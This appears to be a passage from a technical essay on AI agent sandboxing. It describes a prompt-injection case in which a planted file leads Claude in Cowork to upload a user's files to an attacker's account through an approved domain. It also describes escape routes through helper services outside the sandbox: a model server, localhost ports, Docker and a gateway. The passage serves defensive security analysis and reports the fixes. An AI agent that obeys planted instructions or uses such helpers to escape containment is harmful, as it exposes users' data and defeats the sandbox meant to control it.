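A list of approved destinations can fail even if nobody adds to it. An outside researcher showed this with Cowork, which has to be able to contact Anthropic's own servers:

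1. The attacker gets a file into the folder that the user has shared with Cowork. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploads them to Anthropic with the attacker's key.
4. The network filter sees an approved address and lets the upload through, and the files arrive in the attacker's account.

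Anthropic fixed this with a proxy in the virtual machine that accepts only the session's own token. The company now regards approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers, which for most large services includes some way to upload data. Claude Code's usual network filter checks only the server's name, so it can't distinguish the user's account on that server from an attacker's.

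SideKernel's network switch blocks all outside traffic except traffic to the same Anthropic address. Its credential broker might replace an attacker's key with the user's, but Prasakis doesn't report testing this attack.

### A helper service left outside

Sandboxed agents usually depend on some program outside the sandbox, and an attacker may find that program easier to reach. Itach and Luz could change the agent's instructions through the exposed model server without breaking out of NemoClaw's OpenShell container.

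A sandboxed command can also attack local services outside its sandbox. On a Mac, Claude Code has a setting that lets sandboxed commands contact a development server on localhost, but it also opens every other local port. If an old version of MCP Inspector were running there without a password, a command confined to one folder could make it start a program with all the user's permissions. Inspector would then be a confused deputy for code the sandbox was supposed to contain. On Linux, the setting has no effect because each sandboxed command has a private localhost.

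Docker can also give an agent a way out of its sandbox. It doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to exempt it. Anthropic warns that Claude could then edit the project's Docker configuration file and run it outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's gateway offers a more direct way out, because anyone who controls it can turn the container off.

A helper should treat the sandboxed agent as an untrusted caller, require its own token and offer only the functions the task needs.

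These small connecting programs deserve more scrutiny than the sandbox technology itself. Anthropic reports that the virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp held in its products, but code it had written around them failed. This included the network filter in the Cowork case and Claude Code's start-up code, which ran commands from a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder.
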